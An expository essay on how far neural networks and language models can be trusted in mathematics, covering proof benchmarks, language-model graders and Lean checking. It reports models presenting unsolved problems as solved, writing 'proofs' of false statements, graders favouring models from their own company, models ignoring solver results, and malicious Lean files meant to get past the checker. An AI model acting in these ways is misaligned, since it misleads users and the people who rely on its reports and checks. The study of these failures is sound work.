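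Dabelow and Ueda (2024), in *Symbolic Equation Solving via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to linear equations, but without solved examples. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Their network operates a calculator that can copy a term from the equation, combine terms, and add a term to both sides or multiply both sides by it. The network receives a reward only when it isolates $x$ or, if the equation has no unique solution, eliminates $x$. SymPy simplifies the formulas along the way.

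The network's success rate eventually reached at least 99.8 per cent on equations with whole or fractional coefficients. Equations with an additional symbol $c$ were harder, and the best network solved at least 94.2 per cent of each test set. Early in its training, it was paired with a second network whose task was to generate equations the first couldn't solve. Dabelow and Ueda write that the method may fail to find a solution but never produces a wrong one. That is true only if the program tracks the conditions on each step, because dividing by $x$ or by $c - 1$ assumes that the divisor isn't zero. The reward includes a penalty for such assumptions, but the network can still make them.

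These success rates do not compete with classical methods, since elimination solves every linear equation. The interest lies in the kind of failure that remains. For comparison, Dabelow and Ueda gave one of their test equations to ChatGPT 3.5:

$$-\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{3}{4}x = \tfrac{5}{8} + 2x.$$

ChatGPT answered $x = -9$ for an equation whose solution is $x = -\tfrac{33}{50}$, because it had multiplied the two sides by different numbers. A calculator that applies each operation to both sides cannot make that mistake.

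### Where direct output stands now

Those language-model results are too old to show what language models can do in 2026. ChatGPT 3.5 has long been out of date, and so has GPT-4o-mini, a small model that solved 65.5 per cent of a sample of 1,000 integrals in Ünsal and colleagues' test. Dabelow and Ueda expected later models to do better, and they objected to the lack of a guarantee rather than to the score. Shafiq and colleagues make a similar point about the current leading models, which write out the steps of an integration directly, with nothing to confirm that the steps are correct. The survey's discussion of these models gives no success rates.

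Researchers in computer algebra have mostly moved towards using networks to guide reliable programs. Shafiq and colleagues reviewed 76 studies from 2010 to 2025 and found this approach more common than direct output. They attribute this to users' unwillingness to give up exact results. Maple, for example, has twelve integration methods and tries them in a fixed order until one works. One group trained a network to predict which method would give the shortest answer. A bad prediction wastes time or produces a clumsy formula, but it does not affect the soundness of the methods. In another project, a network that chose rules for SymPy's step-by-step integrator cut the number of steps to about a sixth.

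Work on direct output continues for problems where exact algorithms are very slow. One example is the Gröbner basis, a set of polynomials that has the same common solutions as a given set but is easier to work with. Shafiq and colleagues show the system

$$z - x^2 - y^2 + 1 = 0, \quad z + x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 0, \quad z - x = 0, \quad z - y + 1 = 0,$$

whose Gröbner basis gives simply $z = 0$, $y = 1$, $x = 0$. In 2024 a group trained transformers to write such bases directly for systems of up to five variables, and a later study reached thirteen.

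It is easier to check that the output is a solution than to check that no other solutions are missing. Substituting $x = 0$, $y = 1$, $z = 0$ into the four equations confirms that it is a solution. Showing that none are missing requires deriving the new equations from the old ones, which is easy here because adding the first two equations gives $2z = 0$ and the rest follows. This can be hard for large systems, and Shafiq and colleagues call for research on faster ways to check that a proposed basis belongs to the original system.

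### What a failed check leaves open

Integration is a good task for an unreliable network because differentiating its answer is mechanical and exposes errors. Comparing the derivative with the original function at a single point is often enough. When the network integrated $53x^{42}$, the derivative of its answer was $43x^{42}$, which equals $43$ at $x = 1$ instead of $53$.

Accepting an answer is harder than rejecting one, because Richardson's theorem limits how reliably software can test whether an expression equals zero. A system that discards candidates SymPy cannot confirm stays sound but may lose correct answers, while one that accepts candidates when SymPy runs out of time may return wrong ones. Welleck and colleagues counted these timeouts as correct, to be generous to the network, so the true failure rates may be higher than those they report.

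The differentiation check does not help with completeness. If the network is given $e^{x^2}$, which has no elementary antiderivative, all ten of its candidates will fail. But all ten also failed for one in sixteen functions of the form $kx^{42}$, which do have an antiderivative that fits on one line. The user sees the same result in both cases. Trying more candidates makes a missed answer less likely, but it cannot prove that no elementary antiderivative exists.

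Training a network to output "no elementary antiderivative" would not solve this either, because the output would be an unproved claim that can't be checked by differentiation. A failed search by AlphaIntegrator doesn't prove the claim either, since the answer may need a rule that the system lacks or a step that the network never proposed. Its rules cannot show that no solution exists, as elimination does when it reduces an unsolvable linear system to $0 = 1$. Proving that no elementary antiderivative exists requires a theorem such as the one behind the Risch algorithm.

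## How sound are proofs that language models write in prose?

Anyone can check an antiderivative by differentiating it, however the network found it. Most theorems have no such test, so the only evidence for them is the argument. A language model can write a fluent argument for a true statement without proving it.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Take the equation

$$5 - (x - 2) = 5.$$

A careless solver removes the brackets without changing the second sign and gets $5 - x - 2 = 5$, or $3 - x = 5$. A second sign error then gives $x = 5 - 3 = 2$, which is correct because the two errors cancel for these numbers. With $4$ on the right instead of $5$, the same steps give $x = 1$, but the solution is $3$.

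A bad derivation does little harm here, since substitution confirms that $2$ is a solution. It matters much more for a claim about infinitely many numbers. One contest problem from 2025 asks which positive integers $k$ make

$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \cdots + \binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1}$$

a whole number for every positive integer $n$. With $k = 2$, the values for $n = 1, 2, 3$ are $1, 2, 5$. With $k = 4$ they are $1, 6, 41$. Both $k = 1$ and $k = 3$ fail at $n = 2$. A solver that stops there and answers "all even $k$" is right, but it has shown nothing about $k = 6$, or even about $k = 2$ beyond $n = 3$. A test that looks only at the final answer would give it full marks.

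Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They turned inequality proofs into questions with answers that software can check, such as finding the largest $C$ for which

$$\sqrt{x^2 + (1-y)^2} + \sqrt{y^2 + (1-z)^2} + \sqrt{z^2 + (1-x)^2} \geq C$$

holds for all real numbers. Setting $x = y = z = \tfrac{1}{2}$ makes the left side $3\sqrt{2}/2$, which is the correct answer. But trying one symmetric case doesn't show that no other values make the sum smaller. The same shortcut fails on other problems. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are non-negative and add up to $1$, then $a^2b + b^2c + c^2a$ is $\tfrac{1}{9}$ when all three are equal, but it reaches $\tfrac{4}{27}$ at $a = \tfrac{2}{3}$, $b = \tfrac{1}{3}$, $c = 0$.

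The test, called IneqMath, has 200 new problems by olympiad medallists. Five language-model graders check each solution. One compares the final answer with the correct one, and the other four look for missing steps, arithmetic errors, conclusions drawn from special cases, and rounded numbers used in place of exact ones. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five checks. The table shows percentages of problems.

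| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 3.0 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 |
| Average of the models tested | 43.0 | 5.0 |

Missing steps were the most common fault, found in 85.0 per cent of solutions on average, while arithmetic errors appeared in 6.8 per cent. Some of the failed solutions may have contained no false lines, but they were not proofs because they left out steps.

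The graders also made mistakes. Sheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 80 solutions. Three of the four graders that check steps agreed with the humans in 91 to 96 per cent of cases, but the arithmetic grader agreed in only 71 per cent. A limit on the length of solutions also lowered some scores. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31 per cent, though o1 stayed at 8 per cent.

### Human graders at the 2025 olympiad

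The formula with binomial coefficients comes from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students with six problems that require full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to 11 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They ran the first tests within hours of the problems' release, too early for solutions to have reached the training data.

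Each model tried each problem four times. The four human graders had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each problem out of 7 points, using a scheme agreed beforehand.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. At least three of these four models came out after the problems were public, so they may have had an advantage. None of the other seven models scored more than 2.0, and only one of their 168 attempts was a perfect solution.

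Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models' solutions almost always presented the problem as solved, and Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both attempts by o3. The models' failures therefore reduced precision as well as coverage, whereas a solver that answers "unknown" loses only coverage.

In many solutions, the models dismissed an essential step as trivial or extended a pattern from small cases without proof. In one attempt, by contrast, a model called QwQ correctly deduced that every even $k$ works in the problem above but gave only $2$ as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that rewards a single boxed number.

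### Contest and research results in 2026

Those scores date from early 2025 and are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives results from MathArena, a testing project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that is independent of the AI companies. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 earned 98.2 per cent of the points, GPT-5.4 earned 95.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 74.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned 47.0. Language models marked the solutions, and people then reviewed all of them.

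The Putnam, the main mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, provided a more independent test. Its official jury marked six sets of solutions, knowing that AI systems had written them. A DeepSeek model, run inside a larger system for writing proofs, scored 86 per cent, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

These are large improvements, but six problems are too few to show how often a model errs. By the earlier reasoning about error-free tests, a perfect result on six independent problems is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate as high as 39 per cent. *Beyond Benchmarks* itself treats such contests as a guide to general progress, not a reliable way to rank models.

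Research problems are harder to grade because few people can judge the answers. For First Proof, a set of ten research questions from early 2026, the mathematicians who wrote the questions graded the answers. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) considers this more authoritative than any automatic grading. OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model, and its report, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as they could read them.

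### "Proofs" of false statements

Contest problems ask for proofs of true statements, so a model isn't penalized for always claiming success. But researchers often don't know whether a statement is true, and many of their conjectures turn out to be false.

MathArena uses BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements, to test whether language models will claim to prove something false. Its researchers take results from the abstracts of recent papers and make them false, for example by reversing an implication. They then ask a model to prove each statement. The model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it.

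GPT-5.5 passed in 71.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 37.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4.5. GPT-5.4, which scored 95 per cent on the olympiad, therefore offered a "proof" for 62 per cent of the false statements. The olympiad could not have revealed this weakness, just as the integration network's test did not measure how it handled unsolvable integrals.

### Language models as graders

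Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade proofs. The grader receives the problem and the proof, sometimes with a correct solution and a marking scheme. The instructions shown in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which are typical, call for a whole-number score from 0 to 7, a detailed justification and a list of errors.

The most important property of such a grader is its false-accept rate, the share of wrong proofs it accepts. Petrov and colleagues and *Beyond Benchmarks* compare total scores instead, but the totals give a rough substitute for this rate. In 2025 the human graders gave the 11 models a combined 50.6 points out of 462, withholding 411.4. Claude 3.7 gave the same solutions 193.0 points. The extra 142.4 points are 35 per cent of those the humans withheld. The table gives the same calculation for the other graders.

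| Grader | Solutions marked | Withheld points awarded anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | USAMO 2025, 11 models | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 | USAMO 2025, 11 models | 35 |
| o4-mini | USAMO 2025, 11 models | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | USAMO 2026, 3 models | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | USAMO 2026, 3 models | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | USAMO 2026, 3 models | 1 |

These are net figures, so a point wrongly deducted in one place cancels out a point wrongly awarded in another. They also measure partial credit, and a grader can be generous with partial credit without accepting a wrong proof as complete. In 2026, people reviewed the solutions after the automatic grading, which may have brought their marks closer to the automatic ones. Even so, the table shows that the marks depend heavily on the choice of grader, and that a newer model isn't necessarily stricter.

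A model used as a grader can also favour solutions from other models made by the same company. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human marks overall but gave 41.3 per cent more points to solutions from OpenAI models. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points, while the human graders gave it 1.2.

*Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that automatic grading is accurate, with GPT-5.4 as the strongest grader. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They made 48 flawed proofs by planting errors, such as a lemma used without justification, in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO. They measured how well the models' marks agreed with experts' marks on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more heavily than small ones. Two human experts agreed with each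 other at 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 when given a correct solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

Several of the models were also too generous. Given the correct solution, Kimi K2.5 overmarked by an average of 2.2 points out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undermarked by 0.6. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A planted error in an otherwise correct proof is probably harder to spot than the errors models make on their own. Also, GPT-5.4 was not among the four graders that Ospanov and colleagues examined most closely.

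Their proposed remedy is to make the model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then repeatedly rates how fair these defences are, spending more rounds on the marks whose defences rate well. The method raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average overmarking to 0.3 points. But it needs a correct solution for comparison, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

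The clearest false acceptance comes from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs. One problem asked for a proof of a false statement, and some models gave a supposed proof that relied on the false claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, as polynomials in one variable do. Nearly every leading grader gave this argument 0.9 out of 1. On another problem with a false part, models lost marks for giving a correct counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 gave one of them 0.75 because it had not proved what the question asked.

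Cost is another obstacle. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports trying cheaper models as graders. The researchers abandoned them because they were either inaccurate or biased towards the work of certain other models. The best graders would have been too expensive for a test of that size.

### How rare correct proofs defeat a good grader

If a grader accepts 95 per cent of correct proofs and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are correct depends on how often the prover is right.

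| Prover is right | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 190 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 70% |
| 2% of the time | 19 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16% |

The grader is the same in both rows. On hard problems there are simply far more wrong proofs for it to let through. In general, if the prover is right with probability $p$, and the grader accepts correct proofs at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, the precision after grading is

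$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

When 2 per cent of proofs are correct ($p = 0.02$) and the grader accepts 95 per cent of those ($t = 0.95$), a precision of 95 per cent requires it to accept only about one wrong proof in a thousand ($f \approx 0.001$). A grader that works well on contest problems can therefore be nearly useless on open research problems, where correct proofs are rarest.

Trying again makes this worse. Suppose that a problem is beyond the prover, and that the system keeps generating proofs until the grader accepts one. The grader rejects each wrong proof with probability 0.9, so the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is

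$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

SymPy selected the correct antiderivative from fifty candidates by differentiating them, so extra candidates could only help. With a fallible grader, each extra attempt is another chance to produce a flawed proof that the grader accepts.

The 88 per cent figure is correct only if the grader's decisions on the twenty proofs are independent. Petrov and colleagues noticed that models often repeated the same wrong strategy in every attempt. If all twenty attempts use the same argument, the grader will tend to accept all of them or none, and the chance of a false acceptance falls towards 10 per cent.

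Using several graders would also be very effective if their errors were independent. Three graders who must all accept a proof would then let through 86 per cent of correct proofs but only 0.1 per cent of wrong ones. Even with a prover that is right 2 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent of accepted proofs would be correct. But graders tend to make the same errors, and the invented algebra in *QEDBENCH* fooled nearly all of them. Ospanov and colleagues took a majority vote over sixteen runs of the same model, which improved agreement with the experts by only about 5 per cent over a single run, partly because they had set the models to vary little.

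### What speaks for prose

Proofs in prose are still worth having, partly because they can cover mathematics that nobody has yet formalised. In MathArena's tests of May 2026, the best model answered 74 per cent of questions drawn from recent research papers, but it could write a Lean proof for only 17 per cent of a separate set of 41 research theorems. One of these theorems can require thousands of lines of Lean, because the definitions it relies on may not exist in any library. A system that accepted only formal proofs would have rejected correct arguments as well as wrong ones.

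A good prose proof also shows readers why a theorem is true and suggests what else the method might solve. MathArena's human judges found GPT-5.4's olympiad proofs clear and well organised. Errors in prose are often easy to repair, whereas a proof assistant rejects a whole proof over one small gap.

Mathematicians have for centuries settled what is true by consensus among experts, with referees reading papers before publication, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). This system tolerates errors because later readers keep finding and correcting them.

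It also depends on conditions that language models don't meet. Human authors risk their reputations, usually know when a proof is incomplete, and write slowly enough for others to keep up. Refereeing would not work if submissions arrived by the hundred or, given the arithmetic above, if most of them were wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model that it had not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the company's claims.

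Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. This share is higher than MathArena's results in May would have suggested, but more than half of the results have only a prose proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

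The first error was found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements and hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the wrong sign, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

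Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but this counts only the errors that people found in a day, so it is not an estimate of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This would help readers judge how far to trust a proof that has passed only a fallible check, because that depends partly on how often the model fails.

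Checking the rest will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formally verified proof. Other mathematicians found some of the writing unreadable, and a proof that experts can't follow loses the main advantage of prose. One mathematician, according to Information Age, tried to read the solution to a favourite problem and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

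Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The company had been more cautious with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release from August 2026, in which it said it had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. One is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, rests on a consistent mathematical foundation. Outsiders can't yet read the proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

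## How does a checker make an unreliable system's output sound?

A language model that grades proofs accepts some wrong ones, and this ruins precision when correct proofs are rare. The damage disappears if the false-accept rate is exactly zero. With $f = 0$, the earlier formula for the precision after grading becomes

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)\cdot 0} = 1,$$

whether the prover is right half the time or once in a billion attempts. Nobody can show that a language model has a false-accept rate of zero, but people can prove it of a program that checks by fixed rules.

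### Why the proposer doesn't matter

Suppose a proposer produces pairs $(s, c)$, where $s$ is a statement and $c$ is a certificate for it. The system returns $s$ only if a checker accepts the pair. If the checker never accepts a pair whose statement is false, then every statement the system returns is true.

The proof does not depend on any property of the proposer, which could be a neural network, a generator of random text or a person trying to cheat. A better proposer makes the system return more answers, sooner, but the answers are correct whichever proposer is used. Retrying is also safe, because a sound checker never accepts a wrong proof, however many attempts are made. With a fallible grader, twenty attempts at an impossible problem gave an 88 per cent chance of a wrong proof being accepted.

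The argument makes three assumptions:

- The checker is sound, both in its rules and in the code that implements them.
- The statement is the one the user wanted to establish. The solver Sundance failed here when it returned a valid proof about a problem that still contained withdrawn conditions.
- The system releases nothing unchecked. If it counts a timeout as a pass, or lets a language model reword the result after the check, the argument no longer applies.

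It also guarantees nothing about coverage, since the proposer may never find a valid certificate.

### From substitution to algebraic identities

The simplest certificate is the answer itself. To check that $3$ solves $\sqrt{2x+3} = x$, one substitutes it. A claim that no solution exists can't be checked this way, because there is no value to substitute. Take the pair of equations

$$x = 0, \qquad xy = 1.$$

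They have no common solution, and a single identity proves it:

$$y \cdot x - (xy - 1) = 1.$$

If some $x$ and $y$ satisfied both equations, then $x$ and $xy - 1$ would both be zero, so the left side would be zero. But the left side equals $1$ for all values of $x$ and $y$. To check the certificate, a program only has to expand the left side and confirm that everything except the $1$ cancels. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the multipliers $y$ and $-1$.

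The same method works for any polynomial equations $f_1 = 0, \ldots, f_s = 0$. If there are polynomials $g_1, \ldots, g_s$ with

$$g_1 f_1 + \cdots + g_s f_s = 1,$$

then the equations have no common solution. David Hilbert proved the converse in his Nullstellensatz ("theorem of zeros"): whenever such equations have no common solution in the complex numbers, suitable multipliers exist. The certificates are therefore complete as well as sound over the complex numbers.

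Nullstellensatz certificates are sound but incomplete over the real numbers. The equation $x^2 + 1 = 0$ has no real solution, but no polynomial $g$ satisfies $g(x)(x^2+1) = 1$, because the left side is zero at $x = i$. A certificate for the real case has to use a fact about real numbers, such as that $x^2$ is never negative.

Identities can also prove that one equation follows from others. The documentation of the Rocq Prover gives the general form: a polynomial $P$ is zero wherever $P_1, \ldots, P_s$ all are, if some nonzero constant times a power of $P$ is a combination of $P_1, \ldots, P_s$. For example, $x + y = 3$ and $xy = 2$ imply $x^2 + y^2 = 5$, because

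$$x^2 + y^2 - 5 = (x+y+3)(x+y-3) - 2(xy-2).$$

Rocq's `nsatz` command finds the multipliers by computing a Gröbner basis, and its `ring` command then proves the identity. This computation of the basis can be very slow, but an error in it cannot produce a false theorem. Checking the identity can also become impractical, because in the worst case the degrees of the multipliers grow exponentially with the number of variables.

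### Proving that no solution is missing

Suppose a neural network returns $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ as the solutions of $x + y = 3$ and $xy = 2$. Substitution confirms both pairs, but the claim that there are no others needs its own certificate. Here one exists:

$$x^2 - 3x + 2 = x(x + y - 3) - (xy - 2).$$

Both brackets on the right are zero at any solution, so $(x-1)(x-2) = 0$. Then $x$ is $1$ or $2$, and $y = 3 - x$ gives the two pairs already found.

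Substitution establishes $R \subseteq S$, and the second certificate establishes $S \subseteq R$. A sound checker can therefore confirm that a particular answer is complete if the proposer also supplies a proof of completeness. Requiring this proof would have caught the lost root in $x^2 = 3x$. The answer $\{3\}$ passes substitution, but "every solution equals $3$" is false, so no sound checker would accept a proof of it. The method as a whole may still be incomplete, because the proposer may fail to find the solutions or the proof for some other equation.

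Each of these certificates suits one kind of claim. Polynomial identities are of little use for a statement that covers all finite graphs or requires induction. The most general certificate is a full proof in a proof assistant, where the same checker can verify proofs of any statement the assistant's language can express.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an expression of that type, much as $7$ is an expression of the type "natural number". Checking a proof then means working out the type of an expression and comparing it with the statement. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

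```
theorem flip_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The top line states that for any propositions `p` and `q`, given a proof `h` of "p and q", one can prove "q and p". The other lines are tactics, commands that build the proof. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into `q` and `p`. The next two lines prove `q` with the second half of `h` and `p` with the first half.

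According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean processes such code in stages:

1. The parser turns the text into a syntax tree, and Lean expands any shorthand notation.
2. The elaborator runs the tactics and fills in everything the author left implicit. It produces an expression in a much simpler core language, called a proof term. For this theorem the term is essentially `fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left`.
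3. The kernel works out the type of the proof term. Since `h` proves `p ∧ q`, `h.right` proves `q` and `h.left` proves `p`, so `And.intro`, which joins two proofs into one, gives a proof of `q ∧ p`.
4. The kernel compares this type with the statement that the author wrote after the last colon. They match, so it accepts the theorem.

If the two halves were the wrong way round, the term would have the type `p ∧ q`, and the comparison would fail. (In practice, the elaborator would report the error before the term reached the kernel.) The two types need not be written identically, because the kernel can also calculate. For example, it accepts a proof of $4 = 4$ as a proof of $2 + 2 = 4$.

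The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of how it was found. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that even complicated tactics don't need to be trusted, because they must produce a term in the kernel's language. A bug in a tactic can make a proof fail but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. The same is true of an error by a language model that writes the tactics, so the tactics and the model are both proposers in the sense of the argument above.

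The Nullstellensatz certificate fits into Lean directly, here for rational numbers:

```
theorem no_solution (x y : ℚ) (h₁ : x = 0) (h₂ : x * y = 1) :
    (1 : ℚ) = 0 := by
  linear_combination y * h₁ - h₂
```

The last line contains the multipliers $y$ and $-1$. Mathlib's `linear_combination` tactic uses them to build a proof that the two equations imply $1 = 0$. If the multipliers are wrong, the tactic fails and Lean reports an error.

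*Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) connects a language model to Lean. The model suggests several possible next steps, and Lean tries each one on the current goal and discards those that cause an error. A search program can chain the remaining steps into a complete proof. This search is as sound as one that uses only a fixed set of rules, but on exercises from a Lean textbook it automated 74.2 per cent of proof steps on average, compared with 40.1 per cent for the rule-based search.

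Unlike the ideal checker described at the start, Lean's checker does not always halt. According to the Lean Language Reference, specially written input can make the kernel run forever, though Lean's developers know of no case where this happened by accident. A check that never finishes accepts nothing, so this affects completeness but not soundness.

### Axioms and the placeholder "sorry"

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms in use, not that those axioms are true. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, according to Lean's *Axioms*:

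- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if one groups objects by a relation, related objects become equal in the result, as 3 and 15 do on a 12-hour clock.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any type known to have one.

Anyone can add further axioms, and Lean can't determine whether they are consistent. If an added axiom is false, the kernel will correctly accept a proof of $2 = 5$.

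The most common extra axiom comes from the word `sorry`, which authors write in place of a proof they haven't finished. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. This is useful during writing, because the author can test the rest of a long argument first. But it also allows the following:

```
theorem gap : 2 = 5 := by sorry
theorem result : 5 = 2 := gap.symm
#print axioms result
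```

Lean warns about the first theorem but not the second, because the second theorem's own proof is fine. It only reverses the equation in `gap`. In the editor, `result` gets the blue double tick that marks a proved theorem. The `#print axioms` command on the last line reveals the problem by tracing the proof through everything it depends on and listing `sorryAx`. A user can check whether a theorem has a complete proof by running this command and confirming that it lists nothing beyond the three standard axioms.

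The list also reveals some shortcuts, such as using compiled code to do a long calculation and taking the result as an axiom. This is faster, but the user has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that since version 4.29 each such calculation has its own axiom, so a reader can see exactly which results depend on the compiler.

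For AI-generated proofs, the guide recommends more than this. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. It is this cautious because Lean files are programs that can change the notation in which a theorem is written, or even tamper with the computer that checks them.

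The strictest check the guide describes uses a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation from the rest of the computer, exports the proof term, and passes it to the kernel, to an independently written checker, or to both. It also confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. This protects the user from a proposer that swaps the statement or bypasses the check, but not from a mistake in the user's own statement or a bug shared by all the checkers.

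### Should every output pass a check?

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that neural networks should not return unchecked answers to problems with strict rules if those rules can be written down, checking takes little computation and mistakes are serious. They call a system certified only if every output that reaches the user has passed a symbolic check, which applies fixed rules.

A program can check a completed Sudoku grid in less than a microsecond, but finding the solution may take a long search. A network called SATNet solved 98.3 per cent of test puzzles that resembled its training data, which had 31 to 42 digits filled in at the start, but only 3.2 per cent of puzzles with 17 to 34. The rules were the same, so the network had evidently not learned them in a form that worked on puzzles with fewer starting digits.

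A newer network, AKOrN, reached 89.5 per cent on the harder puzzles, but only by generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each one and voting among them. NeurASP satisfied every rule after training on only 25 examples. Its network only reads the digits from a picture, and a conventional solver then solves the puzzle. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal, but they regard the simpler learning task as the design's whole advantage. The 100 per cent figure also relies on the assumption that the network reads the digits correctly. If it misreads one, the solver may correctly solve a different puzzle.

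Kong and colleagues propose a design with a neural proposer, a checker and a conventional solver. When the checker rejects a grid, it reports which cells conflict, and the proposer tries again. If the proposer runs out of attempts, the solver takes over. Every answer the system returns has either passed the check or come from the solver, so the system never returns a grid that breaks the rules.

This proves soundness, but Sudoku is a poor example of why the network is worth including. According to the paper, the network needs about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while a good conventional solver needs about 0.04 milliseconds for even the hardest ones, so using the solver alone would be faster. Proposers are most valuable where no fast solver exists, but the design then has no fast solver to fall back on. In first-order logic, no solver can settle every question, so a system that has run out of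 attempts must return "unknown".

Kong and colleagues also list code generation as a success for their approach, citing a system that raised GPT-4's score on a programming test from 80 to 91 per cent by letting it test and revise its programs. But tests are not a sound checker, because a program that passes a few of them can still fail on other inputs. The remaining 9 per cent of failures is consistent with this. Their theorem-proving example is stronger because Lean checks each step. The prover solved 95.08 per cent of a set of contest problems, and this figure measures coverage, since Lean rejects invalid proofs of the rest.

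Kong and colleagues argue that networks' answers will still need checking, even as the networks get larger. Their better argument is that average accuracy does not show whether a particular answer is right. Even if a network solves 99.9 per cent of puzzles, a user with one grid can't tell from that number whether the network solved theirs correctly, while checking the answer takes almost no computation. They also point out that GPT-5 solved only 33 per cent of a set of difficult Sudoku variants, but GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is no longer among the strongest models.

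They say that a purely neural system with a violation rate below 1 per cent on unfamiliar puzzles would refute their position. Such a system would count against their claim that these networks fail on new kinds of problem, but it wouldn't affect the argument about individual answers, which holds for any error rate above zero.

Language models can already call solvers as tools. Kong and colleagues agree that this can work, but they cite evidence that models sometimes answer without calling the tool, mistranslate the problem into the solver's language, or ignore a result that conflicts with their own answer. A compulsory check outside the model's control stops the model from skipping the solver or ignoring its result, but it doesn't prevent a mistranslation, because the checker would then be working on the wrong problem.

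One reply to the objection that real problems are messier than Sudoku is that a partial check is better than none. In drug design, for instance, a program can enforce the rules for chemical bonds exactly while a network estimates toxicity. The guarantee then covers the bonds but not the toxicity estimate.

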